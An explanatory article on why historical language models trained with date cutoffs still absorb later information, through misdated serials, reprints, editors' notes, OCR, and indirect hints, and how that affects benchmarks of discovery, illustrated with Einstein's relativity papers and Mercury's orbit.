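# Why training data cannot be cleanly cut off at a historical date: how later information leaks in, and what it does to benchmarks

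## What it means to cut a body of text off at a date

A temporal cutoff restricts a language model's training text to what was written up to a chosen date. Researchers can then ask the model about something that became known only later, such as the result of an election, the course of a share price, or the workings of a machine that nobody had yet built. If the later information really is missing from the training text, a model that does well cannot simply be repeating what it read. But the people who build such models have found it hard to keep that information out.

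### Training and surprisal

A language model handles text as a string of tokens, which are words or parts of words. From the tokens so far, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. Training goes through a large collection of text, the training corpus, and at every position compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows. It then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make that token slightly more probable. After billions of tokens, the parameters encode grammar, style and many facts, but they don't record which document a fact came from or when it was written. A page from 1950 included by mistake in a corpus meant to end in 1890 therefore changes the parameters in the same way as the other pages.

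The same probabilities yield a measure, surprisal, of how improbable a text is under a given model. A token with probability p has a surprisal of −log₂ p bits: one bit for a probability of 1/2, two bits for 1/4, about ten for 1/1,000. To compare passages of different lengths, researchers add up the bits and divide by the length. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, work in bits per byte:

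bits per byte = NLL / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the sum of −ln p over the tokens of the passage. Dividing it by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts it from natural-logarithm units to bits. In plain English text, each letter, space or punctuation mark is one byte. Counting bytes rather than tokens allows comparison between models that split text into tokens differently.

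Suppose a model reads the sentence "The tsar fell", which is 13 bytes long including spaces, as three one-word tokens and gives them probabilities of 1/4, 1/64 and 1/32. Their surprisals are 2, 6 and 5 bits, which total 13 bits, or 1 bit per byte. A model whose corpus stops before the Russian Revolution might give "fell" a probability of only 1/2,048, which would raise the total to 19 bits, or about 1.46 bits per byte. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) instead uses bits per character for Chinese, where one character usually takes up three bytes, so its figures are not directly comparable with bits per byte. Surprisal also depends on spelling, subject and prose style, so a high value alone is poor evidence that a fact was missing from the corpus.

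### What a cutoff is for

In machine learning, a holdout is test material that the builders keep out of training. This has become hard to guarantee for models that learn from the web, because test questions and their answers circulate there too. A temporal holdout instead uses questions whose answers became known only after the cutoff date, which is the date after which no information should reach the model.

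Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe one such test in *Introducing talkie*. They trained models on English text from before 1931 and gave them exercises in Python, a programming language created decades later. Each model saw a few sample programs, then had 100 tries at each new one. The models did far worse than models of the same design trained on web text, and every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the samples. In one exercise, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and the model had to write the decoder. It copied the function and changed a plus to a minus. The change is small, but memory is a poor explanation for it because no text from before 1931 contained Python.

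Researchers who study the past use a cutoff for a different purpose, to keep knowledge of later events out of a model. A historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement cannot forget the war that followed, and Broadstreet's *History LLMs* points out that a modern language model has the same problem. In finance and forecasting, this problem is called look-ahead bias, and it arises when a researcher tests a prediction method on past events whose outcomes are already in the model's parameters. Telling a modern model to behave as though the year were 1938 is unreliable. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), later knowledge can still affect the model's answers, especially where that knowledge bears on the question only through cause and effect. Some researchers therefore train a model from scratch on text from before the cutoff, so that, as Kocur (2026) puts it in *Wieszcz-XIX*, it has no later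 knowledge to suppress.

Levine and colleagues go further and describe such models as "contamination-free by construction". But the models rely on date filters, which let some later information through. Even according to the same report, talkie has some knowledge of Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933. Temporal leakage is the general term for information from after the cutoff date reaching the model by any route.

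### Two families of models

Historical language models have cutoffs decades or centuries in the past. Their builders train them from scratch, using only text selected as older than the cutoff. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from seven of these models.

| Model | Text | Cutoff | Parameters | Size of corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | London English, from 1800 | 1875 | 1.2 billion | about 90 gigabytes |
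| GPT-1900 | English | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 22 billion tokens |
| TypewriterLM | English, from 1700 | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens |
| Ranke-4B | English | several, 1913 to 1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens |
| talkie-1930 | English | end of 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens |
| Lüshi-1840 | Classical Chinese | 1840 | 983 million | 1.24 billion tokens |
| Wieszcz-XIX | Polish, from 1800 | 1918 | 47, 107 and 349 million | 6.75 billion tokens |

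Hayk Grigorian, a student, built TimeCapsuleLLM as a hobby project. The figure for its corpus comes from Popular Science's *This AI thinks it’s the 1800s*. Economic historians built Ranke-4B, and Luo and colleagues built TypewriterLM. Liu and Kocur each built the model their paper describes. The token counts are only roughly comparable because a token in Lüshi-1840 is a single Chinese character.

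The builders chose their cutoff years for legal or historical reasons. Levine and colleagues stopped at the end of 1930 because American copyright has expired on works published by then. Luo and colleagues chose the last year before the First World War. Liu chose the First Opium War, which Chinese historians conventionally treat as the start of modern history.

Old text is also scarce, and nobody can write more of it. Luo and colleagues therefore trained on their corpus about two and a half times over, and Liu nearly five times. The scarcity gives every builder a reason to keep a doubtful document, because a stricter filter means a smaller corpus and probably a weaker model. Levine and colleagues estimate they could gather well over a trillion tokens of historical text. In April 2026 they were already training a larger successor to talkie, at about the level of OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020, and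 hoped to release it that summer. There was no sign of it by early December 2026, and in September *Time Machine Experiments* still listed the 13-billion-parameter talkie among the largest models of its type.

The year in a model's name is the intended cutoff, and the training text may not match it. The model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes the base model of Michael Hla's GPT-1900 as trained on 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text. But according to another card, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard 22-billion-token base includes some data from after 1900, and a separate base was trained only on earlier text. The corpus for Liu's first attempt at an 1840 model in effect ended at 1644, with hardly any text from the two centuries before the target, yet it also contained material from the twentieth century. Researchers therefore distinguish the stated cutoff from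 the effective cutoff, the date at which a model's knowledge ends.

The other family is point-in-time models, which come in series with recent cutoffs, usually one for each year, and are used mainly in finance and forecasting. *Time Machine GPT*, a 2024 paper by Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues, aimed to build an early series of models that contain neither the facts nor the vocabulary of later years. Kocur counts twelve models in that series, all small, with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022. Their training data came from news and old versions of Wikipedia pages, reconstructed from the site's edit history. ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, by a group of finance researchers, cover each year from 1999 to 2024. According to Luo and colleagues, the largest models in such series have about 4 billion parameters and corpora of roughly 100 billion tokens for each year.

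Kocur points out that the two jobs differ because the material differs. A news story on the web usually gets its date when it is published. A book from 1890 was printed, kept in a library and later scanned into a file, and the year attached to that file is somebody's claim about the book's date.

### The several dates of one document

Whether a document falls before a cutoff depends on which of its dates counts. Suppose an author finished a novel in 1888 and a firm published it in 1890. In 1950 another firm reprints it in modern spelling, with an introduction and footnotes. A university library buys the reprint and catalogues it under 1890, the year the novel was first published. In 2009 a company scans that copy and converts the images to text. The resulting file has dates of composition (1888), first publication (1890), printing (1950) and scanning (2009), as well as the date in the library's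 catalogue (1890).

The date of composition limits what the novelist could have known, and the date of first publication determines when other people could read the novel. But someone could still change or add to the text until the 1950 printing, and the scanning company could add a line of its own in 2009. Luo and colleagues note that TimeCapsuleLLM produces the phrase "Digitized by Google" despite its 1875 cutoff.

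Builders differ in which of these dates they use, often because they have little choice. Liu uses the date of composition, so a book qualifies if its author wrote it before 1840, regardless of when it was first printed. The Chinese collections give at most a dynasty for each title, so Liu had to work out the dates. Luo and colleagues used the main date in the library record, which is the year of printing for a single book but may be the year the series began for a journal.

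Kocur took one group of literary texts from a Polish online library and filtered them by the period the library assigns to each work. The library assigns a translation to the period of the original, even though the wording is the translator's. Kocur checked the records after training and found that 79 of the texts were translations recent enough to still be in copyright. A cutoff based on date of composition has to use the date a translation was written, not the date of the original.

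The date of composition is not always the right choice either. Suppose a banker's diary of 1885 is first published in 1960. Apart from any editor's additions, it contains nothing later than 1885, so a study of how people wrote and thought in that year can include it. But it doesn't belong in a study of whether an investor could have predicted the market of 1886, because no investor could have read it. According to Kocur, the finance researchers' rule for ChronoGPT is that the text must have been available by the cutoff date.

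### Three standards of cleanliness

People who call a corpus clean may mean any of three things, each harder to achieve than the one before:

1. Every file carries an early date.
2. Somebody wrote every word before the cutoff.
3. Nothing about the corpus depends on later events, including the choice of texts that are in it.

An 1890 novel might be reprinted with a 1950 introduction that praises the author for foreseeing the submarine campaign of 1917, and a footnote that explains how the convoys worked. If the catalogue dates the file to 1890, a date filter will admit it to a corpus with a cutoff of 1913. A model trained on the file could then use the later material to answer questions about naval warfare after 1913. Filtering by year of printing would keep that material out, but it would also exclude the whole text of the 1890 novel.

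A more careful builder might cut the introduction and notes and restore the old spelling, so that every remaining word dates from 1888. Later events would still affect the corpus, because the 1950 publisher chose this novel from all those of 1890 for a prediction that came true. Novels with wrong predictions stayed out of print, and fewer of them were scanned. Correct predictions are therefore more common in the corpus than they were in the bookshops of 1890, and deleting text within the files cannot undo this selection by hindsight.

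A program can easily check that every text is dated before the cutoff, provided the catalogue is right. The builders of the historical models aim for text whose wording also predates the cutoff, and the more candid of them don't claim to have achieved this. Liu claims only to have chosen and cleaned the books with an 1840 cutoff in mind, lists later material that is still in them, and warns against treating Lüshi-1840 as a model that has seen no later text. Even this limited claim covers only the wording, since twentieth-century editors added the punctuation and paragraph breaks.

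Any corpus of old books probably reflects some hindsight, because people later chose which books to keep and scan. Nearly 98 percent of TypewriterLM's text comes from the Harvard Library, so it reflects what librarians there chose to buy and keep, perhaps in part after 1913. Kocur's periodicals are those that certain libraries had digitised. The Polish National Library, which has the best press of the period, is missing because its text was not open to download when Kocur gathered the corpus.

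How much later information matters depends on the question. A stray page about Roosevelt doesn't help a model write Python, and neither does a library's selection of novels. A question about who would be president in 1936 needs a corpus with no text from after the cutoff. If the question is which of two rival theories scientists would come to accept, even that may not be enough, because the number of surviving books on each side may hint at the answer.

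## Reprints, serials and later notes: why old documents carry later text

Later text can enter a historical corpus as a whole document with the wrong date, or as later additions to a correctly dated one. A misdated volume can bring in hundreds of pages about a later period. Additions are usually shorter but harder to find, because the pages around them belong in the corpus.

### Serials with the date of their first volume

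Luo and colleagues asked TypewriterLM, which has a 1913 cutoff, for the year the Republic of Czecho-Slovakia was founded, and it gave November 27, 1918. The year is right, but the actual day was October 28. The first version of the model also described the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and its effect on segregation. The second version doesn't reproduce that answer exactly.

The team searched the training corpus for passages that could have taught the model these facts. They found one describing the new Czecho-Slovak republic in *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a government series that began in 1882. They found another, on the civil rights movement, in the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which began in 1789. It mentions the Voting Rights Act of 1965, so it was written more than fifty years after the cutoff. Luo and colleagues call both passages potential sources, and this caution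 is justified because the Czecho-Slovakia passage dates the declaration to October 18, which is not the date the model gave. The model may have learned of the republic from other pages too. The team has not yet traced another answer, which correctly dates the International Labour Organization to 1919.

Both series passed the date filter because the filter used the main date in each library record. Libraries keep these records in a format called MARC, which has a one-letter code for the type of date and two spaces for years, Date 1 and Date 2. The code determines what the two years mean. The first three columns below give the definitions from the Library of Congress' *008* (2026), the standard for this part of the record. The last column shows what happens when a filter uses only Date 1.

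| Type of date | Date 1 | Date 2 | Effect of filtering on Date 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single date | known or probable year | blank | as reliable as the record |
| Serial still appearing | year it began | 9999 | later volumes pass |
| Serial that has ended | year it began | year it ended | later volumes pass |
| Multiple dates | usually the first year | usually the last year | later parts pass |
| Questionable date | earliest possible year | latest possible year | a doubtful item gets its earliest year |
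| Reprint or reissue | year of the reissue | year of the original, if known | an old text in a late printing fails |

It makes sense for a library to describe a journal's whole run in one record, but the first year of the run is the wrong date to use for a cutoff. Switching to Date 2 would not solve the problem, because Date 2 is 9999 for a serial still in publication. The filter would then reject the whole run, including volumes from the nineteenth century.

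Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) pointed out this property of the records in *Institutional Books 1.0*, before TypewriterLM appeared. They prepared the Harvard collection that supplies nearly all of the model's text. When they counted its volumes by year, they left out periodicals and other continuing publications, because the dates tended to give the lifespan of the publication rather than the year of the volume. They also left out records with missing or incomplete years, such as "18uu". This left 729,604 of 1,075,899 records with a usable date. A model builder who applied the same rule would lose about 32 percent of the volumes, many of them probably old enough to keep.

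Limiting a collection to public-domain works does not keep out all later text. Cargnelutti and colleagues released only volumes they believed were in the public domain, which excludes most recent books. But US government publications are generally free of copyright whatever their age, and both serials that Luo and colleagues identified are government publications. This probably explains how a passage from 1965 or later got into a collection of mostly much older books.

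A corpus can contain many periodicals without having this problem. In the Polish corpus for Wieszcz-XIX, 94.2 percent of the documents from the Internet Archive, a large online library, are issues of periodicals. Each issue has its own file and catalogue record, so the record can give the year of that issue, unlike a single record for a run of 180 years. Kocur found 166,648 documents whose file identifier also contains a year, and that year matches the catalogue year in 98.6 percent of cases. Both years could be wrong in the same way, so the match does not prove that the dates are right.

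Serials may also be the source of talkie's knowledge of Franklin Roosevelt, since its corpus includes newspapers, periodicals and case law. When the model was asked about the president in 1936, its answer gave Roosevelt's term as 1933 to 1937 and named three laws. It dated two of them to 1935, although Congress passed both in 1933. Levine and colleagues attribute the answer to imperfect filtering of the corpus. Roosevelt served until 1945, so the answer looks more like it came from fragments of mid-1930s text than from a modern history book. This is weak evidence, however, because a model can also get a modern account wrong.

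### Dates guessed from names and literary periods

With no years to filter on, Liu used a common shortcut for the first version of the Lüshi corpus. A program looked for the first dynasty name in the opening lines of each book and assigned the book to that dynasty. But many dynasty names are single characters that also occur in people's names. The character 梁 stands for the Liang dynasty (502 to 557), and it is also the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929. The program put Liang's collected works in the sixth century, so they entered a corpus that was supposed to end in 1840. It made the same mistake with a personal name that contained the character for the Yuan dynasty.

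This method had dated the books that supplied half of the training text. Liu searched the 11,980 training files for eight later names and terms and found at least one in 327 files. In 22 of these, the terms appeared so often that the whole work was evidently late. Only about 1.5 percent of the corpus came from the Qing dynasty, which began in 1644.

The errors showed in the finished model's output. When Liu gave it a list of Qing reign names ending with the one current in 1840, it added the next name, for the reign that began in 1851. When Liu gave it "fire-wheel carriage", a mid-nineteenth-century term for a train, its output defined the term as "what is now called a train". A second model, trained on the corrected corpus, produced only a guess based on the word itself, that the carriage got its name from the force of fire. Liu chose these two prompts from fourteen as illustrations, so they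 don't show how often the first model's output contained later information.

To correct the dates, Liu gave a modern language model the title, category, length and first 160 characters of 9,643 books. The model dated 164 of them after 1840, classified 245 as modern critical editions and could not date 825. A modern model's later knowledge is useful here, because it can recognise that Liang Qichao was not a sixth-century author. It also does no harm, since the model supplied only labels and no text for the corpus. But at least four books that the model placed before 1840 appear to be later, including one that mentions the Taiping war, which began in 1850. Another 5,291 books, from Buddhist and Daoist canons, did not go through this check.

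A different error came from Wolne Lektury, the Polish library that files a translation under the period of the original. Kocur removed all 269 works that the library files under the interwar period, along with some of Tadeusz Boy-Żeleński's translations from those years. But eleven volumes of Marcel Proust, which Boy-Żeleński translated in the late 1930s, stayed in because the library files them under an earlier period. Even the French originals appeared between 1919 and 1923, after the corpus's 1918 cutoff.

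These volumes and the 79 translations still in copyright make up 90 texts that are certainly too late, or 0.04 percent of the corpus by bytes. Kocur also calculated an upper limit of 0.38 percent by counting every translation whose translator lived past 1918 and every other work whose author did. Both figures are low mainly because Wolne Lektury supplies less than one percent of the corpus. They cover only this library, not any misdated scans from the Internet Archive.

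Kocur looked at 3,978 scanned files that had not come from a Polish digital library. Thirteen belonged to the Archive's lending collections, which hold modern editions still in copyright, and another 27 were uploads by members of the public with no rights statement. None of these files was marked as later than 1918 in the Archive's date field. Kocur found them only because the records also showed each file's source. Kocur removed the thirteen scans but kept the 27 uploads because nothing in their text looked modern.

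### How often library dates are wrong

In *Estimating the Date of First Publication in a Large-Scale Digital Library*, Bamman, Carney and colleagues (2017) measured how far catalogue dates differ from dates of first publication. They took 2,706 books from HathiTrust, a digital library that combines the collections of several universities, and searched catalogues and bibliographies for the earliest edition of each. In a random sample, 7.1 percent of the catalogue dates were wrong by ten years or more, compared with 10.3 percent in a sample of fiction and 10.8 percent in a sample spread evenly across the decades from 1750 to 1922. In all three samples, fewer than 1 percent were wrong by a century or more.

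Most of these errors don't let later text into a corpus. The researchers changed a date when they found evidence of an earlier edition, so the typical error is an old work catalogued under the date of a later printing. For example, HathiTrust's oldest copy of Jane Austen's *Persuasion* is an 1863 edition, printed 46 years after the novel first appeared. A corpus that used catalogue dates and a cutoff of 1850 would lose the novel but take in nothing written after 1850. The figures are therefore better evidence of how much old text a strict filter discards than of how much later text it lets in.

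The risk comes when a builder tries to recover those lost books. Bamman and colleagues tested a simple method that treats two records as the same work if the first 25 characters of the title and of the author's name match. It then gives every copy the earliest date found among them. This reduced the average error from 3.12 years to 2.36 in the random sample, and from 4.68 to 3.12 in fiction. That helps someone studying when a word came into use, but the method would also date a 1950 reprint of an 1890 novel to 1890, including any introduction the publisher had added.

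The wording of a book can provide a separate check on its date. Bamman and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict a book's year of publication from the words it contains. The model was wrong by about ten years on average in the random sample and eight in fiction. Its predictions seemed to follow the author's language more than the period of the story. Charles Dickens set *A Tale of Two Cities* during the French Revolution and published it in 1859, and the model dated it to 1867. The model is too imprecise to tell a book of 1912 from one of 1915, but such a method might well detect 1960s English in a volume of the House Journal dated 1789. Bamman and colleagues suggest using large gaps between predicted and recorded dates to choose books for inspection.

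Project Gutenberg, a volunteer library of more than 75,000 free electronic books, gives only the date it released its own file in its standard records. Other catalogues sometimes copy that date as the date of publication. Momen, Schaaf and Mehler (2025), in *Filling the Temporal Void*, found that WorldCat, an international library catalogue, lists a magazine story from 1951 under 2021. They tested twenty ways to recover the missing years, using 7,168 books for which Project Gutenberg had recently begun to record the original publication.

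The best method gave a language model the first 5,000 and last 5,000 tokens of a book, where title pages and printers' notes tend to be. It found the exact year for 84 percent of the books, compared with 9 percent when the same model was given no text. Where the best method was wrong, the median error was six years, so roughly 8 percent of all the books were off by six years or more. A builder could guard against small errors by leaving out anything dated to the last few years before the cutoff, but that would not stop the large ones. Momen and colleagues were also looking for the earliest known year of publication, so even a correct answer does not establish when the introduction was written.

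Text created on a computer can be much easier to date. Wikipedia's software records the time of every edit, so a paragraph added in 2015 is absent from the 2014 version of the page. For the Time Machine GPT series, Drinkall and colleagues could therefore rebuild every Wikipedia page, including changes of title, as it stood on December 31 of each year from 2004 to 2023. Printed books have no such edit history, so if a publisher corrects a sentence in a new edition, the only way to find the change may be to compare that edition with an older copy in another library.

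### Later words in a correctly dated text

Editors write introductions and footnotes to explain an old text to later readers, so these are the most likely places to find later information. Research on dating texts does not usually cover them. When Bamman and colleagues dated books by hand, they dated the main work and ignored any supplementary text. For their statistical model, they skipped at least the first 10 percent and the last 6 percent of each book's pages, the average points at which the main text began and ended. Someone building a training set could remove most introductions the same way, but the footnotes would remain.

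Notes are especially hard to separate in Liu's sources. Many of the files come from twentieth-century critical editions, in which the editor's notes alternate with the original text and use the same literary language. That language changed so slowly that a preface from 1890 looks much like one from 1790. Even after cleaning, one medical classic in the corpus still had 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. Another 38 books contained the circled numbers that modern editors use for footnotes, and two had closing notes from 1914 and 1921 about how the copy was made. Many of the Buddhist texts come from a Japanese edition of 1924 to 1934 and include some of its editors' additions.

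Text added by later editors can be old too. Liu reports that another developer trained a small model on Chinese texts from before 1424 and later discovered material by eighteenth-century editors in 19 percent of the documents. This material would not look modern, but it was written more than 250 years after the model's cutoff. The 19 percent includes documents with any amount of such material, and the amount in each may be small.

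How much these additions matter depends on their subject. If the notes in the medical classic explain a disease or a remedy as people understood it in 1924, they would spoil a test of what a physician could have worked out in 1840, but they would have little bearing on a question about the Opium War.

Libraries also add text to old documents. Luo and colleagues found ownership stamps, mottoes, catalogue numbers and notes about donors in the Harvard scans. In the Polish corpus, 3,021 documents contain web addresses, most of them watermarks that digital libraries put on genuine pages from the period. A model can learn very little about the twentieth century from these additions.

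Publishers such as Wolne Lektury also modernise spelling, which changes the language without necessarily adding any facts. But a newer spelling does not prove that a text is late. Before 1918, Polish printers could write the word for "commission" as *komisya* or *komisja*, and official rules then made *komisja* standard. Kocur compared newspapers from Lwów and found that *Gazeta Lwowska* used the newer type of spelling in 5 percent of cases and *Dziennik Polski* in 98 percent. A filter that removed every text with the newer spelling would remove *Dziennik Polski* along with the modernised books.

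Software introduced some of the changes in the Chinese corpus. One of the two collections was available only in simplified characters, which mainland China adopted in the 1950s and which sometimes merge two older characters into one. Liu used a program to convert the collection back to traditional script, but a merged character doesn't show which older character the author used, and the program often produced the wrong one. After the words for poem, book and commentary, it replaced the character that introduces a quotation, roughly "says", with the character for "cloud" about 14,000 times.

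Modern punctuation in these texts can affect meaning more than spelling does. Old Chinese books often had little punctuation, so a modern editor who adds a full stop decides where a sentence ends and sometimes what it means. A model trained on the edited text learns that editor's reading, even if every Chinese character comes from the original author.

### What transcription adds

Most old text reaches a model through optical character recognition (OCR), in which a program converts an image of a page into text. OCR errors can look like later information. In a nineteenth-century Polish encyclopedia, for example, OCR turned the year 1289 into 1989. Such an error may mislead somebody who searches the corpus for late dates, but it adds no information about 1989 to the training data.

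Poor OCR does more damage to the quality of the text. Kocur took twenty short passages from the scanned documents and tried to correct them by hand. In eleven, only 0.68 percent of the characters were wrong. Kocur could not correct the other nine because the OCR program had mixed the lines of neighbouring columns or broken off in the middle of a word. Levine and colleagues suspect that bad OCR is one reason talkie does worse than a model of the same design trained on modern web text.

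Builders therefore have good reason to try newer systems that combine image recognition with a language model, which can use the surrounding words to work out a faint or damaged passage. But these systems predict words based mostly on modern text, and Levine and colleagues report that they inserted modern facts while transcribing historical pages. Suppose a newspaper of 1920 has a smudged line about "the great war". Such a system might write "the First World War", a name that became common only after there had been a second. The newspaper's date would still be correct and the sentence would read smoothly, so neither a date filter nor a check for garbled text would catch the change.

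Anyone who still has the page images can check the transcription against them, but nobody can do this by hand for hundreds of billions of tokens. Levine and colleagues are developing their own OCR system for historical documents.

### An example: *Das Relativitätsprinzip*

In 1913 the Leipzig publisher Teubner brought out *Das Relativitätsprinzip* ("The Principle of Relativity"), a collection of papers by the physicists Hendrik Lorentz, Albert Einstein and Hermann Minkowski. The book was about special relativity, Einstein's theory of 1905, which deals with space, time and light but leaves out gravity. Einstein completed general relativity, which explains gravity as the curvature of space and time, in November 1915. Teubner kept the title and enlarged the book, and by the fourth edition, of 1922, it included the main papers on the new theory. The English translation of 1923 follows that edition,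 which contains eleven papers:

| Paper in the 1922 edition | Year | In the 1913 edition? | Within a 1913 cutoff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorentz on Michelson's experiment | 1895 | yes | yes |
| Lorentz on electromagnetic phenomena in moving systems | 1904 | yes | yes |
| Einstein on the electrodynamics of moving bodies | 1905 | yes | yes |
| Einstein on inertia and energy | 1905 | yes | yes |
| Minkowski, "Space and Time" | 1908 | yes | yes |
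| Einstein on gravity and the path of light | 1911 | no | yes |
| Einstein, "The Foundation of the General Theory of Relativity" | 1916 | no | no |
| Einstein on Hamilton's principle | 1916 | no | no |
| Einstein on cosmology | 1917 | no | no |
| Hermann Weyl on gravitation and electricity | 1918 | no | no |
| Einstein on gravitation and the structure of matter | 1919 | no | no |

Suppose a builder wants German physics up to the end of 1913 and has a scan of the 1922 edition. A filter that uses the year of printing rejects the book. This keeps out the five later papers but also loses the six earlier ones, which the builder may find in the journals that first printed them.

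Now suppose the builder dates each book by its first edition to recover old works from late printings. Under the matching rule that Bamman and colleagues tested, the 1913 and 1922 editions would count as one work if both records gave the title and first author in the same form. The 1922 copy would then be dated 1913 and enter the corpus with all eleven papers.

Training on this book would expose a model to the equations of general relativity and some of the theory's best-known predictions. In the 1911 paper, Einstein calculated that light passing close to the sun should bend by 0.83 seconds of arc (a second of arc is 1/3,600 of a degree). The 1916 paper gives 1.7, about twice as much, because the finished theory also takes the curvature of space into account. The theory also explains a long-standing discrepancy of about 43 seconds of arc per century in Mercury's orbit. If the model later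 answered 1.7 when asked how much the sun bends light, that might look like a discovery, but the figure could equally have come from a book with "1913" in its record.

Even the first edition contains text of different ages. Minkowski gave the lecture "Space and Time" in 1908 and died the following January, and the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld wrote notes on it for the 1913 book. A corpus that ends in 1911 should include the lecture but not the notes. Bamman and colleagues had the same problem with compilations, which made up about a fifth of the books they tried to date, and left them undated. For this anthology, a corpus builder can do better by splitting the file into its papers and notes and dating each one separately. But the builder has to know that the book has several parts, and the library record may list only one title and one year.

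## How later writing gives a discovery away without stating it

Suppose someone building a training set with a 1913 cutoff takes the 1922 edition of *Das Relativitätsprinzip* and removes the five later papers. Everything left was in print by 1913, but it includes Einstein's 1911 paper on gravity and light, which was not in the first edition, published that year. Teubner presumably added the paper because the finished theory of general relativity had shown how much it mattered. A reader who compared the two tables of contents could guess that the next advance would concern gravity, without seeing any equations from after 1911.

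### Measuring a hint

This is indirect disclosure. A text indirectly discloses a discovery X if it doesn't state X, but a reasoner who has read it gives X a higher probability than text from before the cutoff alone would support. The size of the hint depends on the ratio between the two probabilities:

disclosure in bits = log₂ [P(X | earlier and later text) / P(X | earlier text)]

The result is the number of bits by which the later text lowers the surprisal of X.

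Suppose astronomers have eight unexplained observations, exactly one of which calls for a new law of nature, and nothing written before the cutoff favours any of them. The chance of picking the right one is 1/8. A later text that settles the choice raises the chance to 1, so it provides log₂ 8, or three, bits of information. A vaguer text that raises the chance to 1/2 provides two bits. Hints about separate steps add up, so if the astronomers must then choose among four equally likely explanations, a text that settles both choices provides five bits.

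Three bits can change the result of a test that allows many attempts. Suppose a model trained only on earlier text would find X once in 1,000 tries. Three bits raise that to once in 125. Over 100 tries, the chance of at least one success rises from about 10 percent to about 55 percent.

The denominator, the probability based on earlier text alone, is hard to determine because doing so requires a model whose corpus is known to be clean, which is what the builders are trying to make. The measure is therefore more useful for comparing hints than for auditing a corpus.

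Some hints are probably worth far more than three bits. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* that many of the deepest advances in physics began when somebody posed the right question or principle before there was an experiment to test it. They consider this ability the main skill missing from AI systems for physics. If they are right, much of the difficulty of a discovery lies in finding the useful question among a very large number, and later writing that points to that question removes this difficulty.

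### What a hint looks like

A later citation can reveal that an earlier paper was important without describing what it found. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on peas in 1866, but biologists paid them little attention until 1900, when botanists who had reached similar results cited him. His paper therefore belongs in a corpus that ends in 1899. If a 1905 reading list on heredity gets into that corpus with the wrong date and has Mendel at the top, it points to his paper even though it doesn't describe his results. If the corpus holds a thousand papers on plant breeding, singling out one of them gives about ten bits of information.

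Citation counts can have the same effect in tests with recent cutoffs. *ShadowMiner v1* (Choi, 2026) describes a program that proposes research hypotheses using only papers published up to a chosen date. The program ranks these papers by relevance and adds a small weight that depends mostly on how often other papers cite them. If the counts include citations from after the chosen date, they reveal which papers later researchers found useful. The effect on ShadowMiner would be limited, because the weight reorders only papers that are about equally relevant. Choi also concedes that a date boundary cannot keep out ideas, since a model may have absorbed a paper's idea from other text.

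A single word can also be a hint. Physicists began calling Einstein's 1905 theory "special" around 1915, to distinguish it from the general theory. If a library files a reprint of the 1905 paper under "special relativity", a reader can infer that a broader theory exists. "Classical mechanics" similarly implies that some other kind of mechanics came later.

Biographies and obituaries are harder to judge because their subject matter is old. The American astronomer Simon Newcomb died in 1909, and a memoir of him on the website of the National Academy of Sciences (2024) dates from 1916, the year after Einstein completed general relativity. Newcomb's work was over by then, so searching the memoir for later events might turn up very little. But its author, the astronomer William Wallace Campbell, had to choose which of Newcomb's many results to emphasize, and general relativity had just explained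 one of them. Campbell may not have heard of the theory yet, because the war had slowed the exchange of German journals, but a biographer writing in 1930 would have.

Textbooks put old results in the order that makes the new one easiest to understand. A chapter on Mercury at Fizipedia, a physics site of the Budapest University of Technology and Economics, begins with the planet's perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the sun. This point moves around the sun by 574 seconds of arc per century. Newton's mechanics accounts for 531 of these through the pull of the other planets, which leaves what the chapter calls a "stubborn" 43. The chapter then describes a failed attempt to explain the difference by proposing an unseen planet. If someone building a training set cut the chapter off there, before any mention of relativity, it would still show a student exactly where Newton's theory fails.

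### Mercury's orbit before and after 1915

Histories of relativity present Mercury in much the same way. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier found the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit in 1859 and suggested that a small planet, which people called Vulcan, was pulling on Mercury. In *A special centennial* (2016), Sheehan and Misch go from Le Verrier's prediction of Neptune to the puzzle of Mercury, which they call "an early triumph for General Relativity" in their subtitle. Science News' *Classics of Science* (1929) gave the puzzle its own feature, "Mystery of Mercury's Orbit".

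An astronomer in 1910 had several such discrepancies to think about. The table lists five, with the causes that astronomers later settled on.

| Discrepancy known by 1910 | Later explanation |
|---|---|
| Mercury's perihelion moves about 43 seconds of arc per century too far | general relativity |
| The perihelion of Mars moves up to 9 seconds too far | about 1 second is relativity, the rest mostly errors in the data |
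| The plane of Venus's orbit turns at slightly the wrong rate | errors in the data |
| The Moon runs ahead of its predicted position, then behind it | the Earth, which served as the clock, turns unevenly |
| Encke's comet comes back slightly too early | jets of gas from the comet |

Mercury already stood out among the planets. In Newcomb's figures, its discrepancy was about twenty times the margin of error, while Mars's was only about twice the margin. This is partly because Mercury's orbit is clearly oval. The other inner planets have rounder orbits, which makes their nearest point to the sun harder to locate.

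But the people who knew the numbers best did not agree that Mercury was the problem to work on. In 1909 Newcomb called the Moon's fluctuations the most puzzling phenomenon in the motions of the heavens, and suspected some unknown action in nature. The chapter on scientific work in his 1903 memoirs, *The Reminiscences of an Astronomer*, has a separate heading for the Moon's "perplexing inequalities". The Royal Astronomical Society's obituary of Newcomb, which the history site MacTutor reproduces, treats the discrepancies of the four inner planets as a group. It describes a ring of matter between Mercury and Venus as a possible explanation, though Newcomb put little stress on the idea.

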